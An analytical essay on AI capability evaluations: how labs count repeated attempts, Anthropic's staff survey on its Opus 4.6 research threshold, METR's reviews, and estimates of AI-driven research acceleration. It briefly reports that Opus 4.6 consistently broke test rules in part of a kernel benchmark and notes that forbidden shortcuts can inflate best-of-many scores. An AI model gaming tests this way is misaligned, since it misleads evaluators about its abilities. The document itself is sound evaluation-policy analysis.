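### The best of 30 runs

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it ran every automated research test 30 times and usually reported the highest score rather than the average, according to the model's system card. Its threshold at the time was still the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

The choice of rule makes a large difference for rare successes. The last column below shows the average credit an agent would get for a task it solves in 5% of attempts.

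| Test | Rule | Average credit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autonomy tasks, 2024 | At least one success in 10 | 40% |
| Anthropic, hacking challenges, Opus 4.6 | At least one success in 30 | 79% |
| Anthropic, hard software repairs, Opus 4.6 | Average of 10 | 5% |
| OpenAI, hacking contests, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Pass@12 | 46% |
| OpenAI, network attacks, GPT-5.4 Thinking | At least one success in 16 | 56% |
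| OpenAI, internal research problems, GPT-5.4 Thinking | Pass@1 | 5% |

The rule for counting repeated attempts probably decided the result on the hard software repairs. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 tasks, just below the pass mark of 22.5. If Anthropic had counted a task as solved after one success in ten attempts, as it did in 2024, the model would have needed at least one success on only 23 tasks, and it very probably achieved that. The result had little practical effect, because the test concerned a lower threshold whose safeguards Anthropic had already put in place.

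Anthropic recorded a single success on the medium version of a forecasting task as crossing the threshold. Opus 4.6 had to match an expert's prediction error of 5.8, and it beat that in a single trial with an error of 5.76. The margin is under 1%, so another 30 runs might not have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic argued that taking the maximum also protected its results from faults in the tests. Its automated review had found grading failures and other problems that could affect scores, but a few spoiled runs out of 30 hardly matter. The review also found that Opus 4.6 kept editing solutions that already worked and added bugs late in the run, and the maximum would discard most of those runs too. But this argument applies only to faults that lower scores. If a fault or a forbidden shortcut raises the score in one run out of 30, the maximum will select that run. This could have happened here,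 since the same review found that Opus 4.6 consistently broke the rules in two parts of a kernel test.

Changing the scaffold, the software around the model, more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result when Anthropic asked it to make a kernel run faster. Its best speed-up was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need about eight hours to reach 200-fold and 40 hours to reach 300-fold. By that estimate, the new scaffold raised the model's best result from slightly less than a working day of skilled work to more than a working week.

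Thirty attempts with the standard scaffold had not revealed this. Anthropic took the result as a sign that its current tools, more than the model, might be limiting performance. It called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a grey zone.

### Sixteen members of staff

Opus 4.6 scored above the cutoffs on most of the automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. On a set of small research projects modelled on Anthropic employees' work, for example, it scored 0.612, just above the cutoff of 0.6. That didn't prove the model could replace a researcher, since someone can do well on short, well-defined tasks and still be unable to do the job. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

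Anthropic asked people who used Opus 4.6 in real research whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would be more likely than not to turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. It hoped their answers would be more accurate than another fixed set of tasks. It included people who weren't heavy users, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

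At first, 11 of the 16 answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job. Some of the five who gave the latter two answers had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with them, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

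In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. They thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level research, and some had seen it finish a week's work in under a day with some help. But it struggled to manage long, ambiguous projects and to change its plans in response to new information. Anthropic also looked at how staff used the model and found many real tasks it had failed that would have been straightforward for a new researcher. These failures are arguably better evidence than the survey, because they don't depend on anyone's prediction of what better scaffolding could do.

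Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It summarised the survey as finding that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

### METR's review

METR spent March and April 2026 examining that conclusion, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it.

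The main problem was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%". If all 16 had put the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher within three months at 40%, which is far from "very low", Anthropic would still have reported 0 out of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also thought the survey might have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic then followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Still, people may find it harder to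 give a worrying answer in a direct conversation than on a form.

One of the five never answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the response as a no. METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer. The correction changes the total very little, but it matters because the 16 answers were the main evidence and Anthropic reported a unanimous result after an initial split of 11 to 5.

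METR considered the small sample a lesser problem. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all answered no immediately, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would not make people better at answering the question. Because of its own experiments, METR doubted that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that staff could estimate the most anyone might get out of a model they had barely used. The survey question required that estimate, so Anthropic had in effect replaced elicitation by testers with colleagues' guesses about what it would achieve.

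METR also objected that Anthropic had been trying to rule out the wrong thing. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. So a model that couldn't replace any single researcher might still be dangerous.

Anthropic agreed to make some corrections, including one about the missing answer, and METR published both its original review and a version that anticipated those corrections. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. METR's objections did not concern the number of attempts or the choice of the best of 30 runs, since Anthropic no longer relied on the tests that used them.

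Anthropic had already made the unclear threshold matter less. Before releasing Opus 4.6, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, as if each had crossed the research threshold. Anthropic said it did not want to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do. This is a sensible answer to a dispute over elicitation when the extra safeguard is a report, but it would be much harder to accept if crossing the threshold meant halting development.

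In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a future Opus 5. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in its next Risk Report, in August, but with less conviction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but would probably have disagreed without evidence from outside the company. METR had run its own tests, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a whole field of research. But a company deciding how to protect a model it has just trained can't wait for months of public use.

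## Can measured acceleration replace counting attempts?

A company could measure how much faster its AI has improved since it started using agents in its research, instead of scoring attempts. Thresholds on the pace of progress require this measurement. Retries, failures and checking would then count only through their net effect on that pace.

Suppose a team of engineers used to find 20 usable improvements to its training code each quarter. It now runs 2,000 agent attempts a quarter, of which 2% succeed, and the engineers spend half their time checking the results. The agents produce 40 improvements and the engineers find another 10 in their remaining time, so the team's output is 2.5 times what it was. An evaluator can measure this gain without deciding whether an agent that fails 98% of the time counts as capable. If checking took all of the engineers' time, the total would be 40 improvements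 and output would only double.

The company's models may not improve 2.5 times as fast, because many of the 50 improvements may be trivial and progress also depends on computing power, which the agents don't supply. A threshold on the pace of progress therefore has to be based on how much the models themselves improve over several generations. Anthropic and METR both tried to measure this in 2026.

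### Anthropic's August estimate

Anthropic's second Risk Report, from August 2026, covers its models up to 15 July. By then, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. According to ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based tests were also saturated.

CoBench, one test that models had not yet saturated, measures how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic takes a score of 85% to indicate full substitution. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, and 62.8% for "Model 2", which Anthropic kept for internal use. Model 2 was apparently well short of replacing the researchers, but its score doesn't show how much it speeds up their work.

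Anthropic estimated the speed-up from AI separately, and its public report called it significant, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with the private version, which METR also read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

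"Less than two" put Anthropic below its own threshold, but nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. In its review of the August report, METR reasonably thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Two years of progress in one

METR published its own measurement on 5 November, the same day as that review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

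The main public evidence of acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress in one year.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and what to assume about how task difficulty varies. Other reasonable choices gave speedup factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. On the public evidence alone, Anthropic might have sped up hardly at all or nearly threefold. METR's overall judgement is that the factor is about two, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. That judgement also rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

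When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR compared Anthropic's rate of progress over the past year with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledges that the baseline period may have been unusually slow for the company. Anthropic's threshold instead refers to the fastest rate it sustained before AI helped much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a measured acceleration of 1.9 becomes about 1.6.

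Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her reading is defensible because the threshold also covers progress that Anthropic expects, and requires only that automation be a plausible cause. An estimate of 1.9 with this much uncertainty can't show whether the company is above or below two.

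Anthropic's position has moved in the same direction. In a filing for its stock market listing, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra reports. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already urged the industry to improve its models more slowly, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

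### How much faster must the researchers be?

If progress has doubled, AI must have increased researchers' effective labour by much more than two. Cotra estimates how much in three steps.

Cotra starts from two sources of progress, better algorithms and more computing power for training. METR is confident that computing power did not grow faster than before, so algorithms must have supplied the whole acceleration. In Anthropic's own example of a normal year, computing power and algorithms contribute equally, so algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

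Next, finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship, a standard formula in economics, with equal weights:

algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment computing^0.5

If computing power for experiments keeps growing along its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Making progress two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

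Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, the gain in labour must be around tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

The second step matters most, and nobody knows the right weights. With a weight of 0.55 for labour, the range is 3.5 to 7.4 instead of 4 to 9. With a weight of 0.3, which would mean experiments matter much more, the range is 10 to 39. If computing for experiments also grew faster than before, the company needed less extra labour.

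The tenfold gain is in serial labour, as if each researcher could fit ten consecutive days of work into one. Retries don't provide that, because 20 agents that start from the same script are like 20 extra colleagues who never talk to each other. Their work is worth less than 20 consecutive days of work by one person who learns from each failure. If Cotra is right, Anthropic must be getting most of its gain from something other than independent retries.

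Cotra notes that her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff believe. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, they estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12-fold on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered even a fourfold gain in serial labour very unlikely at the time of Mythos, an earlier model.

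### From lines of code to research output

In July, Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and asked what this implied about their research output (Kwa, 2026). The conclusions are his own, and others at METR disagree with them.

Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. With a Cobb-Douglas formula again, and no improvement in the rest of the job, producing eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

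One objection is that code may not be the bottleneck. If researchers could use more code only in proportion to their other work, such as thinking and interpreting experiments, faster coding would help them only by freeing time for that work. Even instant coding would free half of the week, which would at most double the other work and so the useful code. Contributors produced eight times as much code, so either the limit is less strict than this or much of the extra code isn't useful.

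Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task as developers without it. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold and the productivity gain is about 2.1-fold. Researchers also now write low-value code they would once have skipped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa's central estimate of that gain is about 2.5-fold.

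That is a quarter of Cotra's figure, but Kwa's applies to an earlier period and leaves out help with work other than coding. If labour has a weight of 0.55, his higher figure of 2.8 would make algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast. If computing and algorithms contribute equally, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. For Cotra's tenfold gain to be right as well, the benefit must have grown enormously by October or come largely from work other than coding. Both are possible, but the gap between the two estimates is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

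| What the estimate describes | Factor |
|---|---|
| Progress on AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Progress on the index, all developers | 1.4 |
| Code merged per contributor at Anthropic | 8 |
| Researcher output from coding agents alone, Kwa | About 2.5 |
| Labour gain needed to explain doubled progress, Cotra | About 10 |
| Anthropic staff's view of their own speed-up | About 12 |

A company that applied a threshold of two to the wrong row could reach almost any conclusion. People's impressions are also unreliable, even when everyone is describing the same thing. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI tools made them a median of three times faster but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR saw reasons to doubt even the lower figures.

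### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own research, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the lab credited more computing and organisational investment.

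The steady index is stronger evidence than the 88%. An engineer counts as involved whether they spend two minutes redirecting an agent or rewrite everything it produced, so heavy human involvement is compatible with a large speed-up.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, November 2026). This need not contradict the October report. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a great deal while the pace stays the same, because progress would have slowed without it. A threshold on acceleration would miss that kind of dependence on AI. The situation may also have changed since the report, but a remark in an interview is not enough to tell whether it has.

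### What caused the acceleration?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but is substantially uncertain about this. Other causes were probably important in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them with AI's help.

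Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for faster growth in experiment compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

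Tadepalli uses a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research computing a weight of 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain on a logarithmic scale. If that gain is 80% of the total acceleration, labour's share of the total is 44%. But the argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to do, and the public evidence doesn't establish how much research computing it actually added.

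It is also hard to split the credit between the agents and the extra computing at all. According to Tadepalli, the company bought that computing because AI had made it worth buying. Without the agents, the company would have lost much of both contributions.

Davidson also attributes some of the recent progress to reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results, which made research effort more productive. If such a method arrives just as agents become useful, the trend shows a single acceleration, and it is hard to tell how much each cause contributed. Davidson still thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour useless, though shortages could limit progress later.

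The exact share of the acceleration due to automation may not matter much for Anthropic's threshold, because 44% would arguably still be substantial. It would matter more for predicting what happens next, because a company can't keep doubling its research computing as cheaply as it can copy an agent.

### Outsiders depend on the company

Anyone with access to a public model can give it 20 attempts at a task and publish the results, but measuring acceleration requires records that only the company has.

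The public models alone would not have clearly shown Anthropic's acceleration. As Mowshowitz points out, they are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Including recent internal models made that explanation much harder to believe and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in the system card for a recent Haiku model, to METR's 1.9. A company could therefore change its measured rate considerably by choosing which unreleased models to disclose.

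METR had far more access than outsiders usually get, but it did not control what it could publish. Anthropic redacted evidence that included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR reports that the company's stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, since a detailed account of how a lab doubled its speed would be useful to every competitor. But it also makes the public less likely to see the best evidence of acceleration.

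Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that METR's conclusion is wrong, but a framework that relied on such reviews would need access rights that a company could not withdraw.

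### A warning that comes late

A measured speed-up comes from models already in use, so it can't help a company decide how to protect a model it finished training yesterday.

Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, a lead Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress, but it was 12.5 percentage points ahead on CoBench. He suspects that AECI understates Model 2 because Anthropic may not have given a model meant for internal research the full range of general skills. If so, an index of general ability is a poor way to detect the kind of model that could accelerate research most, while CoBench, which is built around research tasks, showed the improvement clearly.

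Publication adds further delay. METR published its finding that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold 16 weeks after the date it concerned. At double the old rate, those 16 weeks contained about 32 weeks' worth of progress. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) had already asked Anthropic for evidence that would be a better leading indicator.

OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical is much slower to trigger, because it requires a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. A critique posted in May 2026 argued that this makes it far too permissive. If "several" means six, and progress jumps overnight from its 2024 rate to five times that rate, OpenAI would make what used to be two and a half years of progress before the indicator was met. It would make even more if the rate climbed to fivefold gradually.

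According to the same critique, nobody can measure the indicator as OpenAI wrote it. The framework doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to decide that two are equivalent. Even the best-measured trends are uncertain. Epoch AI used years of data to estimate how long better algorithms take to halve the computing needed for pre-training, the main phase of a model's training, and the 95% confidence interval was still 4.5 to 14.3 months. OpenAI would have to judge a change in pace from a few months of data and perhaps two or three models.

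The critique proposed instead that development halt once a model's time horizon, as METR measures it at a 50% success rate, reached two months, which is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. An independent body would make the decision. On METR's November figures of a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach two months of working time in about 13 months. This fixed threshold is easier to check than a fivefold acceleration and gives more warning. But time horizons are measured by scoring attempts at tasks, so the independent body would still have to decide how many attempts to allow.

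## Should one success in many attempts count as a capability?

Anyone who scores attempts has to decide whether an agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts has the capability. One view is that any success counts, however rare. Another is that only reliable performance counts. A middle view is that a success counts if a lab could recognise it and pay for the failed attempts. Companies and evaluators seldom defend any of these views in general terms, but their scoring rules imply one of them.

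Three invented cases bring out the differences. In each, a company launches 200 runs of an agent and gets one good result.

- A fast program. One run makes a program twice as fast without changing its output. A timer and a set of output tests can pick it out.
- A sound research idea. The agent proposes 200 ideas that all look plausible to an expert. One would lead to a real improvement, but the only way to be sure which is to try them.
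- A one-off discovery. One run finds a training method that cuts the computing needed for every later model by 5%. The agent never finds another like it, but the company can use the method for ever.

### Any success counts

One view is that a model's best run matters more than its typical one, because companies test for dangerous abilities to learn how bad things could get. AISI also wants evaluators to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. Counting the best run suits research, where a lab can keep one good program out of 200 and delete the rest.

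Anthropic's 2024 rule of one success in ten attempts follows this reasoning, as does OpenAI's rule of one in 16 for simulated network attacks. AISI does something similar when it announces milestones. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* credits a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview with the first completion of Cooling Tower, a simulated attack, after 3 successes in 10 attempts.

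Philosophers disagree about whether doing something once shows that you were able to do it. Mandelkern (2024) argues in *Chance, Ability, and Control* that it does. His example is Susie, a five-year-old who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If someone asks how likely she is to be able to hit it at 3 pm, the natural answer is 0.1%. If ability required control, as the rival view holds, the answer should be zero, because Susie certainly has no real control over where the dart lands.

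By the same reasoning, the agent was able to write the fast program on the run where it succeeded. But Mandelkern is discussing specific abilities, meaning abilities to do something at a particular time and place. He thinks everyone will agree that one success doesn't show a general ability. A threshold concerns what a model can do over months of use, on tasks that nobody has written yet, so his argument supports this position less than it seems to.

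A better argument is that when models succeed at a task only rarely, models released a year later often succeed routinely. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five of six benchmarks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy had.

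At least part of the difference comes from their definition of reliability. They score an agent's consistency on a task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time scores 0.81, because it fails predictably. At a 50% success rate the score is 0, and at 95% it is 0.81 again. An agent whose rare successes are becoming common therefore looks less and less consistent until it succeeds half the time.

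Rare successes don't always come before more frequent ones, though. In AISI's tests, no model had completed Cooling Tower before the newer Mythos Preview did it in 3 of 10 attempts, so an evaluator relying on a single lucky success as a warning would not have had one.

One success in many attempts can count as a capability if a framework limits the number of attempts. The limit answers the objection that almost any model succeeds eventually, because an agent that writes the fast program within 200 runs must have some ability to do the task.

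A single success may not show that the agent can do the task, because it might have copied an answer it saw in training or exploited a flaw in the test. To find out, testers can change the task slightly. If the task is to speed up a program, renaming the variables shouldn't matter to an agent that knows how to do it, while changing the calculation should lead it to a different solution. This works well for an agent that usually succeeds, but if it succeeds once in 200 attempts, testing each variation would take hundreds of runs. Reading the log of the successful run takes much less work, but is less conclusive.

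Counting any success will also put some harmless models over the threshold, so this approach is better suited to early warnings than to levels like OpenAI's Critical, where crossing the threshold can halt development.

All three cases count under this rule. The research idea is the hardest to justify counting, because a company with 200 plausible ideas and no good way to tell which one is sound has gained very little. A defender of the rule could reply that the company can keep the list and, if it later finds a better way to screen ideas, use the sound one without any change to the model.

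### Only reliable performance counts

A company has automated a job when other people can build on the results without redoing the work. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, uses the example of a translator to show why this takes more than a good success rate on each part. The translator has a small risk of error in every sentence, and these risks add up over a long text, as they do over the steps of a research project.

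OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes models by what they do "reliably", which implies that one success in many attempts is not enough. Jaster (2020) defends a general version of this view in *Agents' Abilities*, arguing that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) allows for both answers by distinguishing simple abilities from intentional ones. Someone who rolls a six was able to do so in the simple sense, but an intentional ability requires some control over the outcome.

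Rabanser and colleagues take their standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat unpredictable behaviour as a fault even if average performance is good. They mention pass^k, which measures consistency as the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. An agent with a 95% success rate is almost certain to succeed at least once in 20 attempts (pass@20), but has only a 36% chance of succeeding in all 20 (pass^20).

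AISI's time horizons for hacking use an 80% success rate, so it follows this position for trends, while still crediting a first completion at 3 successes in 10 attempts. The two are compatible because a trend in dependable performance shows how much work people could hand over to a model, while a first completion shows that an attack is possible. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The choice of 80% hardly matters for the newest models on this test, since Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time.

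*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) applies each position at a different stage. Tests on which models succeed less than 10% of the time show developers where progress is possible. Once models master those tests, developers use them to check that success stays close to 100%. The paper also proposes penalising agents that reach the right answer by brute force. This approach makes sense for improving a product, but a company that applied safeguards only after models had mastered the tests would be acting late.

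People who can easily discard failures don't need reliability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes researchers who used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of them and got 16 working viruses, even though a success rate of about 5% would fail a reliability standard.

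The comparison with aviation also gives a reason to count rare successes. Aviation engineers worry about rare errors because they can cause crashes, and US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In a test for dangerous abilities, the event to worry about is the model's success. Rabanser and colleagues themselves leave safety violations out of their overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time may still cause a catastrophe in the other 1%.

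Defenders can answer that automated research differs from a single catastrophic act because a company speeds up its research by accumulating useful results. An agent that produces one in 200 runs adds little if people have to sort through the rest. This is a good answer when people do the sorting, but if a timer can pick out the fast programs, the company can have as many of them as it is willing to pay for.

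It is also unclear whether a single run has to be reliable or the whole system a company uses. Some philosophers have proposed that a model has an ability if, in some set-up, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. They also suggest treating any part of the set-up that never changes as part of the model. If a company always launches its agents in large batches and tests the output, an evaluator could reasonably assess the batch and the tests together. If the true success rate were 0.5% per run, a batch of 600 runs with a good timer would produce the fast program 95% of the time.

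The research idea doesn't count as a capability at any batch size, because more runs only add to the list of ideas to try. The discovery doesn't count either, because the agent can't repeat it. That is hard to accept, since the method works every time and the company doesn't need the agent to find it again. A defender could say that a threshold on the pace of progress would detect the discovery's effects, but only after they had begun.

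### A success counts if a lab could use it

Google's "all-inclusive costs" and Anthropic's factor of 5 both imply the middle view, since each allows failures as long as the total cost stays under a limit. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) turns this view into a scoring rule that compares a model's cost per success with a human expert's cost. The formula covers tokens and extra charges such as outside software. For a research threshold, evaluators would also have to include the staff time spent checking results.

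CSIS counts an ability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", which is a reason to consider who is using the model. A leading lab already has chips, private tests and expert staff. If it mainly lacks engineers to write fast code, an agent that succeeds once in 200 cheap runs could make up for that shortage. The same agent would do much less for someone who had no tests and could afford only five runs.

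Whether a lab could recognise a success depends on the kind of work. McFadyen and colleagues consider it most realistic to tell a model whether its answer is right when an outside check already exists, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. By that standard, testers can use a timer to find the fast program, but they shouldn't pick out good research ideas using a list of which ones later turned out well.

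A price cut or a better test could push an old model over the threshold. Some object to this, and it would be inconvenient for a company, but the danger would have increased, so a rule that ignored the change would be less accurate.

A more serious problem is that the company would be judging its own verifier. If it said its tests could not identify good research ideas, outsiders would find that hard to dispute. An auditor could check by mixing known good and bad results into a batch and counting how many of each the verifier accepted. This would be easy for code, but for research ideas the auditor would first need ideas whose quality nobody at the company knew, perhaps from unpublished projects elsewhere.

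On this view, the fast program counts, and the research idea counts only if the company can screen ideas cheaply. Any rule that compares agents with people is hard to apply to the discovery, because no researcher has found the method and nobody knows what a person would charge to find it. A company could instead compare the cost with the value of the discovery, but it would learn that value only after making the discovery. To judge in advance, it would have to estimate how often such discoveries turn up and what a typical one is worth.

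### One set of results, four scores

Suppose the company adds a routine bug repair to the three cases and runs the agent 200 times on each. An automatic check screens the results, using an AI reviewer for research ideas. People then review whatever the check accepts, running a pilot experiment for the research idea and repeating the discovery at larger scale.

| Task | Good results | Accepted by the check | Cost per run | Cost per review | Cost if a person did it |
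|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 160 | 160 good, 4 bad | $10 | $50 | $200 |
| Fast program | 1 | 1 good, 1 bad | $20 | $50 | $2,000 |
| Research idea | 1 | 1 good, 19 bad | $20 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Discovery | 1 | 1 good, 3 bad | $5,000 | $20,000 | Unknown |

The next table scores these results in several ways. Best-of-200 here means a result picked at random from those the check accepted, before anyone reviews them.

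| Task | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass@200 | Best-of-200 | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 80% | Almost 100% | 100% | 98% | $64 |
| Fast program | 0.5% | 10% | 100% | 50% | $4,100 |
| Research idea | 0.5% | 10% | 100% | 5% | $104,000 |
| Discovery | 0.5% | 10% | 100% | 25% | $1.08 million |
| Average | 20% | 33% | 100% | 44% | |

A company could truthfully report that its agent scored 20%, 33%, 44% or 100%. If the threshold were an average of 50%, only the agent's pass@200 score would exceed it.

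The agent gets credit for the bug repair on every score. The other three tasks all look like failures on pass@1 and successes on pass@200, so neither score distinguishes them. Best-of-200 and cost per accepted result do, because they depend on the check as well as the agent.

The fast program costs about twice what an engineer would charge, well within a fivefold limit. The research idea costs 5.2 times as much as a researcher's, just over the limit. If the AI reviewer had accepted 15 ideas instead of 20, including the sound one, the ratio would have been just under four and the agent would have qualified. Without the reviewer, the company would have had to try all 200 ideas, at 50 times the human cost. Whether the agent qualifies therefore depends mostly on how many bad ideas the reviewer accepts, and few labs are likely to have measured that.

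The discovery is the most expensive result in the table, but it may also be the best value. If the company spends $100 million a year on training, a 5% saving is worth $5 million a year, which would cover the cost of all 200 runs and the reviews in about 11 weeks.

These costs are uncertain, because one success in 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. At $20 a run, a fast program could cost as little as $700 on average or as much as $160,000, so the agent could fall on either side of the $10,000 limit. To estimate the rate to within about a factor of two, the company would need to continue until it has ten successes, which would take about 2,000 runs and cost $40,000. If it applies OpenAI's standard of acting when it cannot rule out an ability, it doesn't have to wait, because the low end of the cost range is well within the limit.

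### Disclosure, gaming and safety margins

A company can avoid safeguards by scoring low on a test for a safety threshold, so it has a reason to make its model look weaker. When reading the results, it is therefore more useful to look for ways it could have done this than to worry that it picked its best results, as it might for a public leaderboard.

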